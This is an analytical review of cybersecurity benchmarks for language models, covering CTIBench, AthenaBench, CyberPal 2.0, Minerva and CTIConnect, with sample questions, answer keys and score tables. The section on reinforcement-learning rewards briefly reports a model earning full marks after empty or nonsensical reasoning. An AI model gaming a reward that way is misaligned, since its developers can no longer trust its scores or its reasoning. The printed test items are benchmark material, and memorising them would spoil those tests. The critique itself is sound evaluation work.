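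The results show no sign that distractors chosen to fool Phi-3-small were unfair to other Phi models, since Phi-3-medium lost fewer points than the other two original models. A more serious risk, as with hard unrelated pairs, is that the most tempting wrong option is a valid link missing from the catalogue. A description copied from one ATT&CK entry usually has only one source, but a mitigation can apply to many techniques, so an expert needs to check the distractors when this procedure is used for relational questions.

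### Matching threats to detections and mitigations

In another multiple-choice task, which is closer to what a defender needs, the model gets a tactic, technique, attack pattern, weakness or vulnerability and must choose a suitable way to detect or mitigate it. Levi and colleagues built the questions from BRON, so the answers depend on the catalogues' links. A question about the Dell flaw could therefore count changing default passwords as a correct answer, even though it would not have helped.

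Mistral's score on this task rose from 56.22% to 70.26% after fine-tuning. The published scores for Llama (55.77% before fine-tuning and 81.95% after) and Phi (67.92% and 81.24%) are doubtful because they are identical to the same models' scores on a different task, in which a model decides whether a description fits a named entry. Mistral's scores on the two tasks differ.

The repeated figures are most likely a copying error and probably belong to the other task, where the fine-tuned Mistral scored a similar 83.66%. If so, the 26-point gain that the researchers highlight for detection and mitigation, which matches Llama's figures, is wrong. The repeated figures also went into the models' average scores.

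In another mapping task, the model assigns a detection rule from QRadar, IBM's security monitoring product, to a tactic or technique. In a third, it chooses among eight possible consequences of a weakness, such as reading data or gaining privileges. Mistral gained 15 points on the rules and 9 on the consequences. The gain on relationship prediction was 45 points, far larger than on any other mapping task in the suite.

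### CyberPal 2.0

The IBM group released a second version in October 2025 and published it at the ICML conference as *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (Levi, Ohayon and colleagues, 2026). They rewrote the training answers as longer, step-by-step explanations. Experts helped design a format for each of 105 kinds of task, and a language model searched for evidence and filled it in. In the tests, the models now had to write out their reasoning before answering.

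The table compares the new models with the general-purpose versions of the models they came from.

| Model | Relationship prediction, original | Relationship prediction, CyberPal 2.0 | CTI-RCM, original | CTI-RCM, CyberPal 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 67.99% | 77.12% | 49.95% | 81.15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.67% | 87.66% | 63.25% | 85.95% |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.48% | 92.93% | 70.50% | 86.00% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 65.42% | 87.66% | 68.95% | 87.40% |

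Among the original Qwen models, the larger ones did better at naming weaknesses, as expected if they know more about security. On relationship prediction, the smaller ones did better, so something other than security knowledge must have strongly influenced those scores.

Models may judge explanations more accurately when the writing style is close to their own, and the results for other open models offer some support for this. Mixtral 8x22B scored 77.51% on relationship prediction, the highest of any model without IBM's training, and Mistral Small 3.2 scored 76.22%. Both come from Mistral, whose models served as teachers for the first version. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model that beat Mixtral on both CTIBench tests in the suite, scored only 65.17%. However, Meta's Llama 4 Scout reached 75.32%, so a link to the teacher models can't be the only reason for a high score.

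The researchers also trained a Qwen3-4B model on the original SecKnowledge data. It scored 65.94% on relationship prediction, slightly below the general-purpose version, whereas Mistral-7B had reached 97.81% after training on data from the same collection. The models differ in size and origin, and training on short answers may prepare a model badly for a test that requires written reasoning. But a model that had learned how the entries relate should have kept some advantage when the answer format changed. The training did teach the Qwen model something, since its score on CTI-RCM rose from 49.95% to 57.80%.

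Levi and colleagues also tested the new models on material from outside their suite. In one test, the models had to identify the technique described in each of a set of threat reports cited in ATT&CK, and the CyberPal 2.0 models beat the originals by 3 to 9 points. On the threat-intelligence part of CyberSOCEval, where a model must select all the right answers about a report and no wrong ones, the 14B model improved by less than 2 points and the 8B model fell from 42.86% to 38.61%. The 8B model did improve under a more lenient rule that gives credit for partly correct answers. All of these gains are much smaller than the 27 and 34 points that the same two models gained on relationship prediction.

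The comparison with leading closed models, such as OpenAI's o1, covered only the two CTIBench tests, so the paper gives no relationship-prediction scores for those models. Others can now measure those scores, because the researchers have released the SecKnowledge-Eval tests on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, along with the largest of the new models, *CyberPal-2.0-20B*. Anyone can also check whether the explanations alone reveal the answer by removing the two entries from each question and seeing whether a model still picks the right explanation more than half the time. But now that the questions are public, developers may include them in training data, so high scores from future models will need more scrutiny.

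## CTIBench and AthenaBench, which ask models to map descriptions to catalogue entries

Levi and colleagues took CTI-RCM, the test in which a model names the weakness behind a vulnerability, from the benchmark CTIBench. *CTIBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models on 4,610 questions in five tasks. Its successor, *AthenaBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025, revised February 2026), collected newer questions and added a sixth task, in which a model chooses mitigations for an attack.

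### The six tasks

| Task | The model reads | The model gives | CTIBench | AthenaBench | Relational? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A multiple-choice question | One option | 2,500 questions, accuracy | 3,000 questions, accuracy | Mostly not |
| Weakness | A vulnerability's description | A CWE number | 1,000, accuracy | 2,000, accuracy | Yes |
| Severity | A vulnerability's description | A severity rating | 1,000, average error | 2,000, average error turned into a percentage | No |
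| Technique | A description of malware or an attack | ATT&CK techniques | 60, F1 | 500, accuracy | Partly |
| Attacker | A threat report without the attacker's name | The name of a group | 50, accuracy | 100, accuracy | Yes |
| Mitigation | A short attack scenario | ATT&CK mitigations | None | 500, F1 | Yes |

The answer keys for weaknesses and severities come from the NVD, those for techniques and mitigations from ATT&CK, and those for attackers from published threat reports. The severity rating follows CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which turns eight judgements (for example, whether the attacker needs an account) into a score from 0 to 10. The score describes a single vulnerability, so the severity task isn't relational.

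GPT-4o wrote most of CTIBench's knowledge questions from pages of ATT&CK, CWE and CAPEC, and people checked them. The published breakdown by source covers 2,400 of the 2,500 questions and has no entry for CAPEC, so CAPEC may account for the other 100. Most of the knowledge questions test recall. When Alam and colleagues told the models to reason before answering, GPT-4's score rose only from 71.0% to 71.8%, and Llama-3-8B's fell from 61.3% to 55.8%. Only GPT-3.5 improved noticeably. The researchers concluded that the questions probably depend more on memory than on reasoning.

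GPT-5 wrote AthenaBench's knowledge questions, each with five options. GPT-5 and a Gemini model then tried to answer them, and people reviewed only the questions that at least one of the two got wrong, removing 279. This procedure favours the two models because it deleted some questions they had failed, while a question with an error in its answer key would have survived if both models chose the same wrong answer as the key.

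The technique task differs between the benchmarks. In CTIBench, a model reads a summary of a piece of malware and lists all the techniques it uses, given the full list of ATT&CK techniques. Alam and colleagues count 397 "unique" techniques in the 60 answers, but Enterprise ATT&CK has only 227 techniques even now, so 397 is probably the total number of labels, or about 6.6 per description. In AthenaBench, GPT-5 turned the description of one technique into a short scenario, and the model being tested has to name that technique. This is closer to recognising a reworded entry than to connecting two entries.

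Attribution can require a model to combine many clues, but one clue is enough in the example published with AthenaBench. The report in that example omits the name of the group, APT41, but mentions its malware families VOLDEMORT, DUSTTRAP and TOUGHPROGRESS. A model that has learned that APT41 uses TOUGHPROGRESS can answer correctly without using the rest of the report. In CTIBench, the researchers replaced both group and malware names with placeholders.

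In the mitigation task, the model must first recognise the technique in the scenario and then name the mitigations that ATT&CK lists for it.

### A vulnerability and its weakness

Alam and colleagues illustrate the weakness task with CVE-2018-15506, a flaw in the media software BubbleUPnP. The description mentions an "XML External Entity Processing (XXE) attack", in which an attacker sends the program a file that refers to an outside resource, and the program loads that resource. According to the rest of the description, the attacker can then read files, capture a login exchange and crack the password, or run commands on other machines.

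MITRE's analysts map the flaw to CWE-611, Improper Restriction of XML External Entity Reference, in three steps:

1. They set aside the results, because what an attacker gains rarely identifies the weakness.
2. They search CWE for "XXE", which leads to CWE-611.
3. They open the entry and confirm that it gives XXE as an alternative name.

The first step takes some judgement, since a careless reader might choose a weakness related to passwords. After that, a text search is enough. AthenaBench's published example is easier still, because the description contains the name of the correct entry, CWE-352. It says that a WordPress plugin is "vulnerable to Cross-Site Request Forgery".

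Other descriptions don't name the weakness. Stanford AIMS Lab's *CTIBench*, a page with the five original models' answers to individual questions, includes a question about a flaw in the database CrateDB that let users read arbitrary files by misusing a function for importing data. The answer key lists CWE-22, path traversal, and only Llama-3-8B, the weakest model overall, matched it. Llama-3-70B answered CWE-73, External Control of File Name or Path, which also fits the description reasonably well.

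In another item, a remote user can log in to a SonicWall appliance with an "existing SSH key". The answer key gives CWE-1188, which covers insecure default settings, and all five models got it wrong. Two of them chose CWE-798, the hard-coded credentials entry from the Dell case, and that answer is defensible. A score on this task therefore combines questions that need little more than matching a name, questions that have several reasonable answers, and questions in between that test whether a model can infer a weakness from a description.

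### Which weakness is unrelated to CAPEC-13?

One of the knowledge questions in CTIBench looks relational. The model has to say which weakness is "not directly related" to the attack pattern CAPEC-13:

- A: improper authorization (CWE-285)
- B: injection in general (CWE-74)
- C: bypassing authentication by changing data that the program assumes is fixed (CWE-302)
- D: SQL injection (CWE-89)

The correct answer is D. According to Stanford AIMS Lab, only Gemini 1.5 chose it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose B, and both Llama models chose A.

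The CAPEC-13 page lists related weaknesses. A model that has memorised the list can answer correctly because SQL injection is missing from it, without knowing what any of the entries mean. The question also favours memorisation because it gives only the attack pattern's number. Even a model that understands the attack well has to remember that CAPEC-13 is "Subverting Environment Variable Values" before it can use that understanding.

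Once a model knows the name of CAPEC-13, it can work out the answer. The attacker changes an environment variable that a program reads. This may be possible because nothing checks the attacker's permission (CWE-285). The program may trust the variable because it assumes that nobody can change it (CWE-302), and the new value may carry commands into another component (CWE-74). SQL injection is the special case of CWE-74 in which that component is a database, and CAPEC-13 doesn't specifically involve databases.

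A model can also rule out B without knowing anything about CAPEC-13. SQL injection is a kind of injection. If injection in general were unrelated to the attack, SQL injection presumably would be too, and the question would have two correct answers. Eliminating B raises the chance of a correct guess from 25% to 33%.

The answer key is also open to dispute because it relies on the absence of a link. An attacker can carry out SQL injection by changing an environment variable that a program puts into a database query, but MITRE doesn't list that case.

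A correct answer could therefore come from memory, understanding, elimination or luck. The models' answers to this one question don't help distinguish between these explanations. If all five had guessed at random, there would have been a 63% chance that at most one was right.

### Results from GPT-4 to GPT-5

The first five rows of the table are the original 2024 results. The others come from Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), who used slightly different prompts and did not test attribution. Their paper, *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report*, describes Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning, a small security model from Cisco. The severity column gives the average error in CVSS points, so lower is better.

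| Model | Knowledge | Weakness | Severity error | Techniques (F1) | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 61.3% | 44.7% | 1.91 | 15.6% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.1% | 67.2% | 1.57 | 31.1% | 44% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 65.4% | 66.6% | 1.09 | 46.1% | 38% |
| Llama-3-70B | 65.7% | 65.9% | 1.83 | 47.2% | 52% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 71.0% | 72.0% | 1.31 | 63.9% | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.0% | 73.0% | 1.52 | 69.6% | – |
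| GPT-5 | 81.9% | 72.8% | 0.97 | 57.8% | – |
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning | 69.1% | 75.3% | 1.44 | 49.1% | – |

Cheng and colleagues criticise the original study for covering only a few models, all of them closed-book. AthenaBench covers twelve, and Alam and colleagues also gave GPT-5 web search on three of the tasks:

| Model | Knowledge | Weakness | Severity | Technique | Attacker | Mitigations (F1) |
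|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.4% | 60.0% | 70.1% | 30.4% | 26.0% | 11.1% |
| GPT-4 | 78.7% | 63.1% | 84.7% | 35.8% | 31.0% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4o | 85.2% | 71.3% | 84.7% | 51.6% | 35.0% | 20.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.1% | 71.2% | 85.4% | 76.2% | 31.0% | 28.4% |
| GPT-5 | 92.0% | 71.6% | 85.4% | 76.0% | 39.0% | 32.6% |
| GPT-5 with web search | – | – | – | 79.6% | 63.0% | 51.9% |

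Neither comparison includes a leading model newer than GPT-5, and newer ones may well do better.

The severity percentages look more impressive than they are. Alam and colleagues divide the average error by 7.7, the range of scores in their data, and subtract the result from 1. GPT-5's 85.4% therefore means it was off by an average of 1.1 points, which is enough to turn a "high" rating into a "critical" one. A model with an average error of two points would still score 74%.

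Leading models have hardly improved on the weakness task. GPT-5 beat GPT-4 Turbo by 11 points on CTIBench's knowledge questions but by less than one point on its weakness task. On AthenaBench's newer vulnerabilities, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 all scored between 71.2% and 71.6%. Cisco's model, with only 8 billion parameters, beat GPT-5 on CTIBench, and the largest CyberPal 2.0 model reached 87.4%.

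Many of the remaining questions probably have several defensible labels, and training on thousands of labelled vulnerabilities probably teaches a model which one the NVD tends to use. If those questions instead required a deeper understanding of security, GPT-5 should have an advantage over these small models. Knowing which label the NVD tends to use helps with labelling vulnerabilities consistently, but it is not the same as understanding the flaws better.

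GPT-5's low score on mitigations also seems to come mostly from failing to recall the mitigations for each technique. The mitigation and technique tasks use the same source and date range, and GPT-5 recognised the technique in 76% of scenarios. If it had also remembered each technique's mitigations, its F1 would have been roughly 76% rather than 33%. The prompt lowers the score further by requiring exactly four mitigations even when the answer key has fewer.

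The effect of web search fits this explanation. Search raised GPT-5's score by 3.6 points on techniques but by 19.3 on mitigations, which ATT&CK lists on each technique's page. In one scenario, an attacker with brief access to an office connects a TinyPilot, a device for controlling a computer remotely, between a PC and its keyboard. Without search, GPT-5 recommended network segmentation (M1030), so that nobody could reach the device from elsewhere. With search, it found the technique's page and gave the expected answer, limiting hardware installation (M1034). The first answer was marked wrong, although it would also have hindered the attacker.

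### The margin of error with 60 descriptions

CTIBench's technique task has only 60 descriptions, so the choice of descriptions has a large effect on the score. For an average over *n* descriptions, the 95% margin of error is approximately

margin = 1.96 × *s* / √*n*

where *s* is the standard deviation of the scores on individual descriptions. The researchers did not publish *s*. For an average of 64%, like GPT-4 Turbo's, it can't be more than 0.48, which gives a margin of 12 points. A more typical value of 0.25 gives about 6 points. The margin on AthenaBench's 500 scenarios is smaller, at 3.7 points for GPT-5.

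To check for memorisation, Alam and colleagues used the 60 descriptions to compare each model's results on malware reported before and after the end of its training data. GPT-4's F1 was 65.4% before and 62.1% after, while Gemini's rose from 43.6% to 52.6%. With about 30 descriptions in each group and *s* at 0.25, only a difference of more than about 13 points would be distinguishable from chance. No model's difference was that large, so the check can't rule out a moderate effect of memorisation. GPT-4 had a larger gap on attribution, identifying 58% of attackers in older reports and 42% in newer ones, but that test has only 50 reports.

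Yang and colleagues give a standard deviation of 2.8 points for GPT-5's technique score, calculated from five runs on the same 60 descriptions. It therefore reflects how much the model's answers vary between runs, but does not measure how the score would change with other descriptions.

Some of the newer technique scores are hard to explain by knowledge alone. GPT-5 scored 12 points below GPT-4.1, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B scored 28.2%, while the smaller GPT-OSS-20B scored 47.8%. The models may differ in how many techniques they list or in how well they follow the required format. For example, Yang and colleagues say that DeepHat-V1-7B, which scored 0.4%, often failed to put its answer on the last line, where their program looked for it.

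### How AthenaBench refreshes its questions

CTIBench's questions are fixed, and later models may have trained on them. AthenaBench comes with a program that collects new ones. For the weakness task, it works as follows:

1. The user chooses a range of publication dates. Alam and colleagues used 1 January to 31 July 2025.
2. The program downloads every vulnerability that the NVD published in that period.
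3. It keeps only those with exactly one weakness.
4. It removes duplicate descriptions and any with fewer than 25 words.
5. The researchers use 2,000 of the remaining vulnerabilities as questions, with the NVD's labels as the key.

Anyone can repeat this with later dates to get vulnerabilities that cannot have been in a model's training data. The new questions may be harder or easier than the old ones, so a fair comparison requires testing every model on the same set. For models trained on data from after July 2025, the 2025 questions may have been in the training data.

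The method works less well for techniques and mitigations. The program selects techniques that MITRE created or modified between January 2024 and July 2025, and a modified technique can be many years old. GPT-5's rewriting prevents models from matching exact phrases, but the technique and its mitigations may still be in their training data.

These benchmarks also need refreshing to keep their answer keys correct. The answer to AthenaBench's published example of the technique task is T1562, which MITRE has since revoked.

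The rewriting has other drawbacks. Alam and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5 may have a modest advantage on questions it wrote. *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026), a review of AI for police who respond to cyber incidents, describes the mitigation scenarios as too technical for first responders.

### Cisco's test on recent vulnerabilities

Yang and colleagues built a similar check for CTIBench. Their test, CWE-Prediction, is CTIBench's weakness task with 3,000 newer descriptions, which cover 263 types of weakness. The descriptions come from 2025 CVE records and from security advisories that GitHub published in 2024 and 2025. All 17 models scored lower on CWE-Prediction than on the original task, by an average of 6.8 points.

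| Model | CTIBench weakness task | CWE-Prediction | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 53.1% | 47.3% | 5.8 points |
| Llama-Primus-Merged | 66.5% | 55.0% | 11.5 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.0% | 68.2% | 4.8 points |
| GPT-5 | 72.8% | 70.1% | 2.7 points |
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning | 75.3% | 70.4% | 4.9 points |

The new questions are probably harder than CTIBench's, perhaps because of the GitHub advisories or a different mix of weaknesses. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 5.8 points lower on them, and memorisation is unlikely to explain the drop because the model's training data ends in December 2023, before the vulnerabilities in either test were published. Memorisation may explain part of the larger drop for Llama-Primus-Merged, a model with extra security training, but GPT-5's results show little sign of it. The original CTIBench study also found no advantage for older material,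 with four of its five models doing slightly worse on vulnerabilities from 2021 than on those from 2024.

Newer questions also don't prevent a model from matching names. In the published example from CWE-Prediction, the description contains the phrase "Improper Neutralization of Input During Web Page Generation", which is the full name of CWE-79, so the model only has to recall the number.

A second test in the Cisco report, CTI-Reasoning, has 200 multiple-choice questions based on CWE and CAPEC. Yang and colleagues describe it as a test of multi-hop reasoning, but their one published example has no clear second hop. In it, the model has to pick a likely reason why CAPEC-625, an attack that induces faults in mobile devices, succeeded against a company that guards its devices well. The correct option is poor electromagnetic protection, and the question involves no other catalogue entry.

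GPT-5 scored 64.3% on this test and Cisco's model scored 41.1%, or 52% and 21% after correction for guessing. Cisco's small model beat GPT-5 at labelling vulnerabilities but was far behind on questions about how attacks work. Cisco hasn't released either test, so others can't check how many of the questions involve more than one entry.

### Using the answer keys as training rewards

A program can check the answers in most of these tasks, so developers can also train models on them. *Minerva* (Alam, Piplai and colleagues, 2026) presents 32,000 training questions in 16 tasks. For example, the model reads a vulnerability, a detection rule or an attack scenario and names the matching weakness, technique or mitigations. None of the tasks links attack patterns to techniques.

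They trained models by reinforcement learning, which makes answers that earn high rewards more likely:

1. The model writes eight answers to the same question.
2. A program compares each answer with the key and gives it a reward between 0 and 1. A correct technique earns 1, and the right technique with the wrong sub-technique earns 0.5. For a set of mitigations, the reward is the F1 score.
3. The program subtracts the average reward of the eight answers from each reward and divides by their standard deviation.
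4. Training makes answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

Suppose two of the eight answers are right and earn 1, and the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 = +1.7 and each wrong one gets −0.6.

If all eight answers earn 0, the model learns nothing from the question. This happens often with rare entries. A model that finds the right answer 5% of the time has a 66% chance (0.95⁸) of failing all eight times. The researchers therefore added a step for questions on which no answer earns the full reward. They show the model the correct answer and ask it to write a justification. After filtering out poor justifications, they train the model to produce the remaining ones from the original question alone.

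Llama-3.1-8B improved greatly on the four AthenaBench tasks that match its training:

| AthenaBench task | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness | 48.4% | 68.8% | 71.6% |
| Severity | 76.0% | 87.6% | 85.4% |
| Technique | 17.4% | 48.4% | 76.0% |
| Mitigations (F1) | 6.7% | 42.1% | 32.6% |

The GPT-5 scores come from the AthenaBench paper, whose prompts may differ, so the comparison is approximate. The small model was also trained on 7,780 questions that asked for the mitigations ATT&CK lists for a scenario, and the AthenaBench answer key uses the same lists. Many of the test answers had therefore appeared in its training data, although the scenarios were new. Its scores don't show that it understands defence better than GPT-5, which recognised far more techniques.

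The weakness task gives better evidence of learning, because the researchers trained only on vulnerabilities from before 2025 and tested on ones from 2025. Cisco's model shows a similar pattern. It also went through reinforcement learning, which raised its score by 5.8 points on CTIBench's weakness task and by 6.0 on the newer vulnerabilities in CWE-Prediction, so it had learned something that applies to new descriptions. Its score on CTI-Reasoning fell by 2.9 points, which is within the margin of error for 200 questions.

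Alam and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B improved by an average of 24.6 points on the four tasks it had trained for, but by 5.1 on eight others. One of the eight involves matching detection rules from the company Elastic to attack techniques. The model gained 26 points on it, having trained on the same task with rules from other sources. The average gain on the other seven was 2.1 points.

Two Qwen models improved more on tasks they had not been trained on than on the ones they had. Both started as base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, so they may have improved largely by learning to answer in the required format.

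Once developers train on a benchmark's answer key, a high score is weaker evidence of general understanding. It still shows that a model can assign the catalogue's labels to new descriptions, which is what some users need. But the model also learns any errors in the key. If the NVD uses a broad label where a narrower one fits better, training rewards the model for choosing the broad one.

The overlap can also affect which version of a model the developers choose. Alam and colleagues saved several versions during training and selected among them partly by their scores on AthenaBench-Mini, a public sample of the benchmark. Five of the final tests together contained 8,000 questions, 900 of which were also in AthenaBench-Mini. They disclosed this and repeated the comparison without those questions. Their full method still beat ordinary reinforcement learning for three of the four models, but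 did slightly worse for the fourth.

A model rewarded only for its final answer can also learn to answer correctly without sound reasoning. In early training runs, Yang and colleagues found that their model gave correct answers after empty or nonsensical reasoning, sometimes just the word "No", and they had to add a penalty to stop it. Those answers would have received full marks on CTIBench's weakness task, which scores only the CWE number on the last line.

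## CTIConnect and MITRE-QA, which compare memory with lookup

Analysts can look things up in the catalogues, but the models that Alam and colleagues tested answered almost entirely from memory. Two newer benchmarks, CTIConnect and MITRE-QA, compare memory with lookup. Cheng and colleagues presented CTIConnect at the KDD conference in August 2026. It has 1,860 questions and builds on the 691 in *CTIArena* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025). *MITRE-SAGE* (Habibzadeh, Feyzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2026) introduced MITRE-QA, which has 3,000 questions, together with a system for answering them.

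### Nine tasks and three conditions

CTIConnect has four tasks about links between catalogue entries, two about matching passages from threat reports to entries, and three about combining information from several reports. Cheng and colleagues tested ten models, from the small LLaMA-3-8B to GPT-5, under three conditions: closed-book, plain retrieval and tailored retrieval. Plain retrieval used the question's wording to find the closest entries, usually five. With tailored retrieval, the model first adapted the query to the task.

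The table shows the average F1 of the ten models on the first six tasks. When a question has one correct answer and the model gives one answer, F1 equals accuracy.

| Task | Closed-book | Plain retrieval | Tailored retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability to weakness | 10% | 67% | 97% |
| Weakness to vulnerability | 2% | 61% | 94% |
| Attack pattern to technique | 6% | 69% | 98% |
| Weakness to attack pattern | under 1% | 64% | 97% |
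| Report passage to technique | 54% | 54% | 60% |
| Report passage to weakness | 44% | 54% | 57% |

These results come from a subset of 691 questions. Cheng and colleagues ran only three of the models on all 1,860, and those three scored 1.0 to 3.5 points lower overall than on the subset.

The models seem to depend almost entirely on lookup for questions about attack patterns and techniques. From memory, they scored between 2% and 11%. With tailored retrieval, they scored between 93% and 100%, and LLaMA-3-8B came within six points of GPT-5. The subset has 100 questions of this type, so the margin of error is about 9 points for a score of 69% and 3 points for 98%. The gains are far too large to be chance, but they don't by themselves show what the models lacked when answering from memory.

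### The closed-book questions gave only a number

The appendix to *CTIArena* contains the prompts. In the closed-book condition, the question about techniques began "Based on your knowledge, which MITRE ATT&CK technique maps to" and ended with the attack pattern's identifier, such as CAPEC-2, without its name or description. The prompts for the other three linking tasks had the same form.

CAPEC-2 is "Inducing Account Lockout", in which an attacker uses a system's protection against repeated failed logins to lock out legitimate users. The expected answer is T1531, Account Access Removal. The connection is easy to see from the two names, but a model that receives only "CAPEC-2" has to recall which attack pattern has that number, work out or recall the matching technique, and then recall the technique's number. If it got each step right 40% of the time, independently, it would score about 6%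 (0.4³), the same as the average in the table. A security expert would probably do no better without the catalogue.

The same difference explains why LLaMA-3-8B scored much lower on CTIConnect's vulnerability-to-weakness task (5%) than on CTIBench's version (45% when Alam and colleagues ran it, 41% when Levi and colleagues did). CTIBench gives the model a description of the vulnerability. In this condition, CTIConnect gives only a number such as CVE-2024-10644, from which a model can tell little more than the year. To answer, it must have memorised that record, among more than 200,000 others, or guess a common weakness. Claude Sonnet 4 did best in this condition, with 26%.

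CTIConnect may have changed some of the wording of its questions. An example question in its paper describes a flaw that lets attackers find valid usernames, and asks for the weakness. But GPT-5 scored only 15% on this task closed-book, compared with about 72% on both CTIBench and AthenaBench, where it read descriptions. GPT-5 would be unlikely to have scored so low if CTIConnect's closed-book questions had also included descriptions.

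Cheng and colleagues concluded in the first version that most models had not learned the links between catalogues. The scores support only the narrower conclusion that the models had not memorised which catalogue numbers belong together. Compared with the closed-book condition, retrieval also gave the models information about both the entry in the question and the possible answers. A closed-book test that described the entry in the question would have separated these two effects. CTIBench provides a rough version of that test for vulnerabilities and weaknesses.

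### Rewriting the query in the catalogue's words

For the linking tasks, Cheng and colleagues call their tailored method "Extract-then-Retrieve". According to Cheng and colleagues, it works as follows:

1. The model reads the description of the entry in the question and extracts the security content, such as the type of flaw, how it works and what an attacker gains.
2. It restates this content as key phrases in the vocabulary of the catalogue that contains the answer.
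3. An embedding model converts the phrases into a vector, a list of numbers that represents their meaning.
4. The system compares this vector with the vectors of the catalogue's entries and retrieves the closest ones.
5. The model reads those entries and chooses an answer.

In the published example, a flaw lets an attacker tell whether a username exists from how long the server takes to respond. The model turns this description into three phrases: "observable discrepancy", "state information exposure" and "information disclosure". The search then finds CWE-203, Observable Discrepancy.

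In this example, the model named the correct weakness before the search began and needed the search only to find its number. It could not have written the first phrase without some idea of how response times relate to information leaks. If this example is typical, the model does the most important relational step during the rewriting, using what it learned in training, and "lookup" is a misleading name for the whole process.

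Rewriting also helped the model choose among the search results. Plain retrieval found the correct entry for 84.5% of the linking questions, but GPT-4o's F1 was only 67.7%, so it missed the correct entry in about one in five cases where the search had found it. After rewriting, the search found the correct entry 98.5% of the time and GPT-4o's F1 was 97.7%, so it almost never missed a correct entry that the search had found.

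Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the order of the results. Plain retrieval ranked the correct entry about fourth on average, among similarly worded entries, and rewriting moved it up. If they are right, GPT-4o relied partly on the order, because a model that could tell which entry fitted would recognise it in fourth place as well as in first.

Two general methods for improving search helped much less. Using a second model to reorder the 50 best results raised GPT-4o's F1 score to 70.8%. Letting the model search up to three times, refining its query after each round, raised its F1 score to 73.2%. Cheng and colleagues infer that the main obstacle is the difference in vocabulary between catalogues, but the much higher scores with their own method may have another explanation.

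### Some of the search results may have contained the answer

In *CTIArena*, the lookup step fetched the official record for the identifier in the question. The prompt then included the attack pattern's description, its "Related MITRE ATT&CK techniques" and a short description of each technique. For a pattern with one recorded link, the model only had to copy the technique's number from the prompt. The ten models averaged 97% with these records in the prompt.

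Tailored retrieval in CTIConnect produced almost the same average, 98%, supposedly without giving the answer away. But the descriptions of the method conflict. Cheng and colleagues describe a search purely by meaning in the paper's text, but a combination of "semantic" and "exact" matching in its overview diagram and on the project page. The project page also lists technical identifiers among the things the model extracts from the question, and the diagram shows a sample CAPEC record with a field containing the linked technique. If exact matching on an attack pattern's number retrieves that pattern's own record, the model can copy the answer, as it could in *CTIArena*.

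The scores on vulnerabilities and weaknesses make copying more plausible. With tailored retrieval, the models matched the official label 97% of the time, and even LLaMA-3-8B reached 91%. Yet leading models that read the descriptions match the official label in only about 70% of cases. Seeing five similar weaknesses might help a model find the right area of the catalogue, but it can't show which of two reasonable labels an official chose, as a record containing the label would.

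Questions in the opposite direction provide stronger evidence. The model is given a weakness and has to name a vulnerability that is an example of it. A common weakness such as cross-site scripting has thousands of valid answers, but the answer key for each published example lists only one. In the first version, Cheng and colleagues scored the answers by exact matching. In the second, they extracted the identifiers from each answer and compared them with the key, and they didn't mention accepting other valid vulnerabilities.

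A model that names a genuine cross-site scripting flaw is therefore likely to be marked wrong. The closed-book average of 2% is almost meaningless, since nobody could deduce which example the benchmark's developers picked. This is less of a problem for rare weaknesses. One published question is about CWE-1231, which concerns hardware lock bits that software can change after they are set, and few vulnerabilities are likely to have that label.

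The high score with retrieval is just as odd. If 100 vulnerabilities fit a weakness equally well and a search returns five of them, the one in the answer key would be among the five only 5% of the time. The model would still have to choose it over the other four. A 94% average is possible only if something points to that particular vulnerability. The collection of vulnerabilities might have been very small, or the weakness's record might have listed the expected example, as the retrieval prompt in *CTIArena* did.

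Another table in the CTIConnect paper adds to the confusion. To check whether the results hold for both older and newer material, Cheng and colleagues split each task's questions by date. They do not name the model they used, but on four of the six tasks the two halves average out to GPT-4o's scores in the main table. The other two tasks don't match:

| Plain retrieval | Older half | Newer half | GPT-4o in the main table | Best model in the main table |
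|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability to weakness | 96.8% | 100% | 69% | 75% |
| Weakness to vulnerability | 100% | 100% | 63% | 70% |
| Attack pattern to technique | 72% | 73% | 72% | 76% |

No model in the main table comes close to the scores in the first two rows, so those scores must come from a different experiment or contain a mistake. If they come from a different experiment, the system may have looked up the identifier directly and found a record that contained the link. Either way, the two rows can't show that the main results are stable over time. The row for attack patterns and techniques looks sound.

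This doesn't prove that the models copied their answers on the attack-pattern task, because an ATT&CK search for "account lockout" could well find Account Access Removal without any recorded link. The simplest way to find out would be to remove every cross-reference from the records, rerun the test and see how far the 98% falls.

### Passages from threat reports

A model cannot copy the answer in the same way when it has to match a passage from a threat report to a technique, because no catalogue records which technique a sentence in a blog post describes. Annotators chose the answers by reading the reports. In one question, the passage says that the operators of the Cuba ransomware encrypted files and gave them the extension ".cuba", and the expected answer is T1486, Data Encrypted for Impact.

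Given a description of behaviour, models averaged 54% closed-book, far above the 6% for attack patterns, even though they still had to remember the technique's number. This fits the explanation that the identifiers in the linking questions were the main difficulty.

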